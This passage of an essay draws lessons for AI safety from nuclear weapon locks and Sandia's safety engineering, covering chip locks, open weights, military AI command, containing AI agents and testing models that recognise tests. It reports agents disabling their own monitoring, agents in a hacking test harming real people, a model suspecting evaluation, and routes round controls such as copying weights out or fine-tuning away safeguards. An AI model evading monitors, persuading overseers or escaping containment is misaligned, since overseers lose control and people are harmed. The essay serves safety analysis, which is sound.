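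The design is meant to hold even if the AI model tries to get around the restriction. But the design still needs a way to decide when to slow the chip. Ma and Forzani leave detection to other researchers and suggest either an on-chip monitor or a signed command from a trusted authority. Using signed commands brings back the problem of guarding the keys.

### General-purpose chips and old chips

A nuclear warhead has one use, and almost everybody agrees on when it should stay locked, but the same AI chip can be used for drug discovery or malware. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that their device could not distinguish a search for software flaws to repair from a search for flaws to exploit, because the computation might be identical. They hope researchers will learn to describe more of the important differences in technical terms, and suggest using inspections and intelligence to supply the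 missing context.

Chip locks suit rules about quantities better than rules about intentions. Hardware could plausibly enforce "no training run above this size without approval," but "no bioweapons research" would be much harder to enforce. Proponents could spare most users by exempting small clusters and permanently allowing some kinds of work, but the locks would then miss any dangerous work that needs little computing power.

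There is also the problem of chips that companies have already sold. The United States owned the weapons it wanted to lock, and it still took decades to fit them all. Chips belong to thousands of owners, some of them in hostile countries. Petrie expects a new chip to take years to design and manufacture, and longer to displace existing ones. He cites an estimate by Luke Emberson and David Owen that the total computing power of Nvidia chips doubles every ten months. If that continued, every new chip had a lock, and nobody retired an old one, the unlocked share after 30 months would be

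2⁻³⁰ᐟ¹⁰ = 2⁻³, or one-eighth.

This is fairly good news for proponents, who mainly want to control the largest and newest training runs. But the older chips, though only an eighth of the new total, still provide all the computing power that existed when the locks were introduced. Someone with enough of these chips could still train whatever the chips could train before, and probably something better, because training methods keep improving.

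Gomes (2026) reports in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. A lock would help in future cases because a smuggled chip would stop working when its licence ran out.

### Copied weights

Unlike a stolen warhead, stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) can be copied any number of times. Many developers also publish their weights. The best downloadable models are only about three months behind the best publicly available closed ones.

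Locks that applied only to companies with closed models might hold back a dangerous ability for only about three months before anyone could download a model that had it. This estimate is rough because it comes from benchmark scores, which may not track the ability in question, and because leading companies have stronger models that they have not released. A lock on every large cluster would do more, because developers of open models need large clusters too. But no lock on future training can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

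Safety training inside the model doesn't solve this. Gomes cites an experiment by Qi and colleagues in which as few as ten training examples, costing less than $0.20, compromised a model's safety training. They did this to a closed model through the developer's own paid service, so keeping weights secret is not a complete defence either. Once someone has the weights of a small model, they can run it on an ordinary computer without a cloud provider monitoring them.

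Petrie and colleagues propose encrypting a model's weights before they leave the chips that trained it, so that only approved chips could decrypt and run them. This would extend the lock from training to use and let a foreign customer run a model privately without being able to copy it or remove its safeguards. It works only for developers who want to keep their weights secret, or whose governments require it.

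Sastry, Heim and their co-authors argue instead that as long as more computing power produces better models, the most capable ones will come from a few organisations that governments can regulate, and that society can use those models to defend itself against weaker, uncontrolled ones. That may work in cybersecurity, where defenders can use the better model to find and fix flaws first. It is less reassuring where attack is much easier than defence, because past some level of ability, a model three months behind the best may still be dangerous.

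Gomes accepts that open weights carry risks but thinks restricting them would push users towards smuggled chips, offshore providers and software that nobody monitors. He prefers to let weights circulate and put the safeguards in the hardware that runs them. Nobody would then have to suppress a file, but small models can already run on consumer machines, which would be the hardest to bring under such a system.

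### Who would hold the keys?

PALs enforced a chain of command that already existed. American law and military practice gave the president the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the locks made it harder for anyone to use them without the president's approval. Nobody has comparable authority over the world's AI chips. A chip lock would require creating that authority. Petrie leaves who should hold it outside the scope of his paper, but mentions national regulators and the members of an international agreement as options.

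Sastry, Heim and their co-authors write that spreading control among several parties makes it harder for one reckless developer to act alone, but also gives every party with a veto great power over technical progress. They warn that companies might capture the regulator, or a government might use the locks to suppress dissent. Criminals, or an AI system acting against its operators, might also take over the switch and shut down computers that people depend on.

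Losing the signing keys could be as bad as having them stolen, because if an attacker destroyed every copy, every chip that relied on them would stop working permanently. Petrie suggests keeping encrypted backups in several places. A broken connection would also stop chips once their licences ran out, so he proposes making each licence last for days, with satellite links or couriers as a fallback. General Lemnitzer had a similar worry about PALs in 1962. As with PALs, the remedy involves a trade-off, since anyone who steals a chip can keep using it until its licence expires, provided it stays switched on.

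To guard against abuse, Petrie and colleagues would require several major states to approve each rule, so that no single state could easily use the system for its own political ends. States could also limit the devices to verification, without hardware that enforces rules, and so gain no new coercive power. Petrie and colleagues argue that governments convinced that AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons will probably impose some form of oversight anyway, so it is better to have a system that protects privacy and that several countries control.

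The verification-only version seems to me the most defensible. It addresses the fear of a kill switch, as long as outsiders can confirm that the chip doesn't contain a hidden one. The proposal is to publish the designs and let rival states take apart a sample of finished chips. Unlike a PAL, however, this version would only detect that a state had broken the rules, not prevent it from doing so.

Enforcement also would not bind every country forever, because a country that can make its own advanced chips could leave the agreement by making them without the device. A simple game-theoretic model by Petrie and colleagues suggests that an agreement could hold if others would detect a defector soon enough to keep its chance of winning the race at or below 75%, if members put the chance of catastrophe without coordination at 10% or more, and if they do not regard winning as far better than the existing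 balance of power. Governments disagree widely about the chance of catastrophe, so the model mostly shows what they would have to be persuaded of.

### Command of automated forces

The comparison is closest in the military, which already has a commander and a force to control. *Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, starts from how human armies work. Soldiers generally obey, but they can question an order, carry it out slowly, or refuse it if it is plainly illegal. A hacked message or a treasonous general therefore has to get past many people who might not cooperate.

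Automation removes those people. One pilot can already direct several drones, and a lead drone can turn a general instruction into separate tasks for a swarm. If militaries automate one layer after another, a few people at the top could eventually control most of the force, and nobody below them could refuse an order. A foreign hacker, someone planning a coup, or a misaligned AI system would then need to compromise only a few points. Torges expects competition to push militaries to automate even if they see the danger, because automated forces are faster and do not tire.

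He finds three kinds of safeguard in nuclear command that militaries could adopt:

- *Integrity of command* means that the force acts only on genuine orders. Militaries would authenticate orders cryptographically and protect the systems that carry them.
- *Containment* means that one compromised point leads to a partial loss rather than a total one. Militaries would limit how much of the force any one point can reach, and avoid a weakness that all of it shares.
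- *Soundness of command* means checking the order itself, either by requiring more than one party to commit the force or by letting units lower down refuse on narrow grounds such as illegality.

PALs belong mainly under integrity, and they share its main limitation. A cryptographic signature proves who sent an order, but not that the order was wise or lawful. It also offers little protection if an AI system in the middle of the chain has gone wrong, because that system may hold valid keys and can use them to sign bad orders. Containment matters more in that case, but it may be difficult if a military runs the same model on all its drones, because they will all have the same flaws.

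Torges argues that commanders have good reason to want integrity and containment, because both protect their control. But soundness limits what commanders can do, and they usually have to agree to it. The history of PALs supports him if "commander" means the person at the top. Kennedy's locks restrained his officers, who objected, but presidents have not accepted a similar lock on their own decisions.

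Commanders could also make a reasonable military case against soundness. A drone that refuses illegal orders might refuse a legal one by mistake, and an enemy who knew its criteria could try to trigger refusals with false information. Requiring a second person to approve an attack takes time, and speed is one of the main reasons to automate. Both objections are versions of the old complaint that a lock might stop a weapon from working in a war. But PALs eventually gave the military more freedom in where to place its weapons, which it wanted. It is harder to see what a commander would gain from a force that can refuse his orders, except perhaps some protection from a successor or usurper who takes control of it.

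## What can AI safety learn from Sandia's engineers and Bob Peurifoy?

By 1972 Sandia had a working version of ENDS, but the weapons already in service did not have it. Bob Peurifoy, who became the laboratory's director of weapon development in September 1973, spent the next 17 years trying to get those weapons refitted or retired. Much of what outsiders know about his campaign comes from Eric Schlosser's book *Command and Control* (2013), for which he interviewed Peurifoy and Stevens.

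Peurifoy began by reading the accident reports, which he said "scared the hell out of me". No weapon could enter the stockpile without his signature, and he used this power to require ENDS in every new design, refusing to sign the release papers for any bomb or warhead that lacked it. He could also be devious. When SAC finally accepted PALs for its bombs, its aircraft needed new control boxes from Sandia, and Peurifoy quietly had his engineers add a generator for the unique signal to the same boxes.

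### The Fowler Letter

The armed services held the older weapons, so Peurifoy could only argue for changing them. His vice president, Glenn Fowler, agreed that the bombs and missiles carried by aircraft were a serious risk, and arranged a briefing for Sandia's senior managers in February 1974. Stevens reports that their reactions ranged from indifference to opposition. Two vice presidents argued that asking for a refit would imply that Sandia had made mistakes, that new weapons would replace the old ones anyway, and that research was a better use of the money. In April, Fowler and Peurifoy briefed Major General Ernest Graves of the Atomic Energy Commission, who listened but took no action.

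On 15 November 1974 Fowler put the concern in writing. He recommended that the government retire or refit seven types of weapon over the following decade and replace four more with new designs. Until then, he wanted officials to warn the Secretary of Defense and to keep these weapons on alert only where national security absolutely required it. Peurifoy recalled an uproar in Washington, because nobody could now plausibly deny having known. Officials responded by ordering detailed safety studies of each weapon, which Stevens regards mostly as a delaying tactic.

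In 1975 Stan Spray began showing officials the charred hardware from his team's tests, in what became known as the "Burned Board" briefings. Graves and Don Cotter, a senior Pentagon official for atomic energy, reacted so angrily that their comments, according to Stevens, "defied reason". But Cotter's executive secretary, Colonel Dick Brodie, soon acted to make insensitive high explosive mandatory in the one new weapon then in development. Brodie later joined Peurifoy's team and in 1977 drew up a list of the most dangerous weapons, with a timetable for dealing with them. By mid-1985 Stevens estimated that the engineers had given about 245 briefings to 2,200 people, about 800 of them from outside Sandia. By 1990 the total audience had reached about 5,000.

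### The case for leaving the weapons alone

The armed services saw their job as being ready to use the weapons. After the Navy's trouble with the W47, they had some reason to distrust safety improvements. Withdrawing thousands of weapons for refitting would also have been disruptive.

Cost was another obstacle. Schlosser puts it at about $100,000 per weapon, and cites a government estimate of $360 million to refit the Air Force's two most common bombs. The Defense Nuclear Agency warned that the money would probably come out of the budget for future weapons. The $360 million was less than 4% of the $10 billion or more that the Air Force planned in 1979 to spend equipping B-52s with cruise missiles. That year the Pentagon agreed to refit some weapons, as long as this did not interfere with buying new ones. Work on the Mark 28 bomb began in 1984 and stopped a year later when the money ran out.

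The opponents' best evidence was the accident record. There were 31 serious nuclear weapon accidents from 1950 to 1968 and one from 1969 to 1990. The end of airborne alert probably explains much of the drop. The Air Force also improved firefighting at its bomber bases, and by the late 1980s it could say that few of the older weapons remained and that those would soon be retired.

However, that count omits a fire at Grand Forks, North Dakota, on 15 September 1980, when a B-52 burned with nuclear weapons aboard. The wind happened to blow the flames away from the weapons. Roger Batzel, the director of the Livermore laboratory, later told senators that if the wind had blown the other way, the result could have been worse than Chernobyl. In 1988, SAC was still loading its alert bombers with about a thousand SRAM-A missiles, whose warhead, the W69, had been on Fowler's list 14 years earlier.

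### How the last weapons came off alert

In February 1988 Peurifoy wrote to Troy Wade, the acting head of weapons programmes at the Energy Department, which had taken over the Atomic Energy Commission's weapons work. Stevens records that Peurifoy got no reply. Sandia's president then raised the matter with the department's undersecretary, who agreed that it was serious and said that Wade was the right person to deal with it.

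The same year, Gordon Moe, a former Sandia engineer and White House adviser, led a review of how the department managed weapon safety. He used the SRAM-A as his example of what had gone wrong. His panel's recommendations included keeping the Secretaries of Energy and Defense fully informed of serious safety issues. Moe briefed officials around Washington, with little effect.

In spring 1989 Senator John Glenn happened to visit Sandia, and Peurifoy got 30 minutes with him. He showed Glenn a picture of the Grand Forks fire, a list of officials he and his colleagues had already briefed, and Moe's study. Glenn asked what the Energy Secretary, James Watkins, thought of the issue. Peurifoy said Watkins did not know about it. Glenn was about to travel with Watkins and promised to raise it with him.

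Watkins heard Moe's briefing and took the problem to the Defense Secretary, Dick Cheney, but the first result was another study. In May 1990 Congress held hearings and the *Washington Post* ran a series of articles on the weapons. Cheney took the SRAM-A off alert in June and made the decision permanent in December. By Stevens's account, that removed the last deficient weapon from operational deployment, 16 years after Fowler's letter.

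### Lessons for people who work on AI safety

AI safety writers, relying heavily on Schlosser, have drawn several lessons from this history. One is that technical safety was less inevitable than it looks in hindsight. One-point safety and the strong and weak links depended on non-obvious insights and on little-known engineers who pushed for them.

Other lessons are about how to get things done inside a bureaucracy. Peurifoy probably achieved more by withholding his signature than by giving briefings. By the late 1980s, safer designs had replaced most of the 11 weapon types in Fowler's letter, largely because the military kept ordering new weapons and Peurifoy would not release them without ENDS. The equivalent at an AI company would be a safety engineer who must approve every new model before release. Spray, by contrast, said that he had no authority and did not want any. His group reported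 to senior management rather than to the design teams, and he thought designers listened to him because he was independent.

Sandia's engineers may also have spent years warning the wrong people. Moe worked on weapons issues at the White House in the early 1970s and does not remember anyone from Sandia approaching him. He thinks he would have passed the warning to his superiors. In his view, the engineers needed to reach someone senior who would personally be blamed if a weapon went off, and they did not do that until they reached Watkins.

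Most of this evidence comes from the engineers and their friends, and Stevens admits that his account of the SRAM-A episode is open to other interpretations. The Cold War was also ending when the Pentagon relented, which made old weapons easier to give up. Peurifoy's persistence explains why he had his case ready when Glenn arrived, but it is less clear how much it explains Cheney's decision.

### High-reliability engineering and AGI

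Whether Sandia's engineering methods would work for AI is a separate question. In 2021 Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote that people worried about an AI catastrophe were making a very foolish mistake by rejecting safety practices from other engineering fields. He later called for hundreds of pages of specifications, setting out required behaviour and acceptable errors for each application. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who once worked at a firm that built missile guidance systems and part of a solar probe, replied in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*

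As Byrnes describes the method, engineers first establish exactly what a device must do and what conditions it will meet. They then build a model that predicts the device's performance from the properties of its parts. Finally, they test the device, mainly to compare its measured performance with the model's predictions, because a mismatch shows that they have overlooked something even if the device passes.

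Byrnes doubts that anyone could write such a specification for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. He imagines an AGI that founds and runs a company as Jeff Bezos did. Nobody in 1994 could have specified how Amazon should run a cloud-computing business, because no such business existed. He still thinks AGI needs this kind of engineering, because there may be no second attempt once such systems are acting freely in the world. He does not know how to do it, but guesses that the specification would have to describe the AI's motives rather than its actions.

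Some readers thought Byrnes had set the target too high. One suggested aiming for very high reliability on narrow tasks. Byrnes answered that a car can be reliable on a dry indoor track and still fail at speed in cold rain. Another reader suggested combining many AIs, so that those that work properly compensate for the few that don't, but copies of one model can all fail from the same cause. A third proposed specifying only the outcomes to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them.

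ENDS is a good precedent for that third idea because its designers set out to prevent a single outcome. But a nuclear yield is easy to define, while Byrnes argues that a capable AI would find loopholes in any list of forbidden actions. He adds that if developers could make the AI respect the spirit of the list, they would hardly need the list.

### How safe is safe enough?

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, object that AI lacks the agreed risk thresholds that other safety-critical fields use. They trace these thresholds to the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr, who proposed that nuclear power should expose nobody to a yearly risk of death above about 1 in 10,000. Engineers now also use four "safety integrity levels", the strictest of which allows a protective system to fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed.

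In fields such as nuclear safety engineering, a safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system meets a threshold someone has already set. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that AI companies have borrowed the term but set their own targets, using undefined words such as "catastrophe". They want elected representatives and the public to decide how much risk is acceptable.

The nuclear case supports the need for a threshold better than it supports their account of who sets one. The Walske criteria set a standard, and Peurifoy could show that the older weapons did not meet it. Without that standard, the Fowler Letter would have been only one laboratory's opinion. But Walske set the criteria in a classified letter after discussions with Sandia engineers, and the public had no say.

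A threshold for AI would also need a unit, as Walske's did. Suppose that a company's monitoring system has to stop 10,000 dangerous actions a day across all its users (an invented number), and that it just meets the strictest integrity level. It would still miss

10⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 1 dangerous action a day.

That might be tolerable if the action is deleting a file, but not if it is helping someone make a biological weapon.

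In a study of weapons transport between 1973 and 1977, Stevens's group compared the estimated risk before and after each possible precaution, which did not require trusting the absolute size of the estimates. Aircraft crashes at take-off and landing accounted for most of the estimated risk, so the government stopped shipping the weapons by air. AI developers could rank safeguards the same way before anyone agrees on a risk threshold.

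### ENDS for an AI agent

None of these works applies the three ENDS principles to an AI agent (a model that carries out long tasks using software tools), so the following is an original sketch. Suppose a company wants an agent to write software but not to change the live system its customers use.

- *Isolation.* The company runs the agent on a separate network with one narrow gateway to the live system. It keeps passwords and the controls for monitoring the agent on the far side of the gateway.
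- *Incompatibility.* The gateway opens only for a signal that the agent cannot produce. A strong link's signal does not have to be secret, because a fire does not go looking for it. An agent can search files and copy what it finds, so the company would need a cryptographic signature from an employee's own device, approving one particular change. This is closer to a PAL than to a strong link, and the agent might still persuade the employee to sign.
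- *Inoperability.* The agent depends on something that fails early. For example, its access to computing power could expire every few minutes unless the monitoring system renewed it, so that disabling the monitor would also stop the agent.

The last of these addresses a problem that ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026), which described agents interfering with the systems meant to watch them. As with the thermal race in a burning warhead, the agent has to lose its computing power before it can break through the gateway. The design fails completely if the agent has already copied its weights to a computer outside the company's control.

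### Testing something that can recognise a test

When Spray's team burned a circuit board, they could expect another board of the same material to char at about the same temperature, whether or not anyone was measuring it. AI developers know much less about what happens inside their models. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to break models into understandable parts and explain how the parts interact. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete account has proved difficult and that the team now favours work likely to help safety within 18 months. Some of the team's tools already help monitor models in use, but they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) announced a similar change at Google DeepMind.

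A model may also notice that it is being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute examined a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and found that in 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). That does not show that the model behaved differently as a result, but it makes good behaviour in a test harder to interpret.

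Brewer's figure for weapon parts illustrates how much this could matter. It takes about 700 clean tests to give 50% confidence that a part's failure rate is below one in 1,000. If a sceptical tester of an AI model counted only the 4% of runs in which the model showed no suspicion, the 700 tests would shrink to 28. With the same confidence, those would support only a failure rate below about one in 40 (because 0.975²⁸ is about a half). This count is deliberately pessimistic, since the other 672 runs probably provide some evidence.

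Monitoring models in use is becoming harder too. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than they expected. One cause, which Lindsey describes, is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning.

Sandia had a similar problem with ordinary software in the 1980s. Jim Gosler, one of its engineers, wrote a program, announced that it contained a malicious routine, and challenged teams of expert attackers to find it. The teams knew the routine was there and still could not find it. Gosler then demonstrated it to Sandia's senior managers at a briefing Peurifoy had arranged. After that, Stevens writes, the question of whether Sandia could rely on software as a safety device or a lock "seemed moot".

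One reply is that limits outside a model can work even if nobody understands the model. A computer with no network connection cannot send anything over the internet, whatever the model running on it does. Sandia used the same reasoning for Sprint, an Army missile designed to shoot down incoming warheads. Stevens recounts that engineers could not predict how some of its circuits would behave in an accident and had no time to redesign them. Safety rules therefore forbade crews to connect the nuclear warhead until the missile was about to go into its silo. This was inconvenient, but it meant that crews could handle the missile before then without anyone having to predict what the circuits would do.

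UK AISI responded in much the same way to its own accident, in which AI agents in one of its hacking tests used their internet access to act against real people. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest tests, tightened internet access and began monitoring the tests as they ran.

The weakness of such limits is that people eventually want to use the system. Sprint's crews had to connect the warhead at some point, and an agent cut off from real systems cannot do much of the work people want from it. Verma (2026) adds in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do, and that people cannot contain what they cannot see. A company can build a barrier without understanding the model behind it, but it still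 has to notice when the model gets through.

### Wider objections to the nuclear analogy

Critics of the nuclear analogy usually point to other differences. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The objections it lists include that AI is general-purpose, digital and hard to detect, that private companies do much of the development, and that people disagree about the risks. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) adds that a civilian reactor programme can run without the steps needed to make a bomb, whereas no such line separates peaceful AI systems from harmful ones.

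Most of these differences make it harder to control who has AI and what they do with it. The testing problem would remain even if one responsible company had the only copy of a model.

Hatz argues that comparisons can be useful even when the technologies differ, because they supply concepts and warnings about what will not work. The works in the review on domestic safety regulation are fairly optimistic about adapting rules from nuclear power and other high-risk industries. Some propose requiring developers to show that certain risks stay below thresholds set in advance. Developers would need tests that predict how a model will behave once people are using it.
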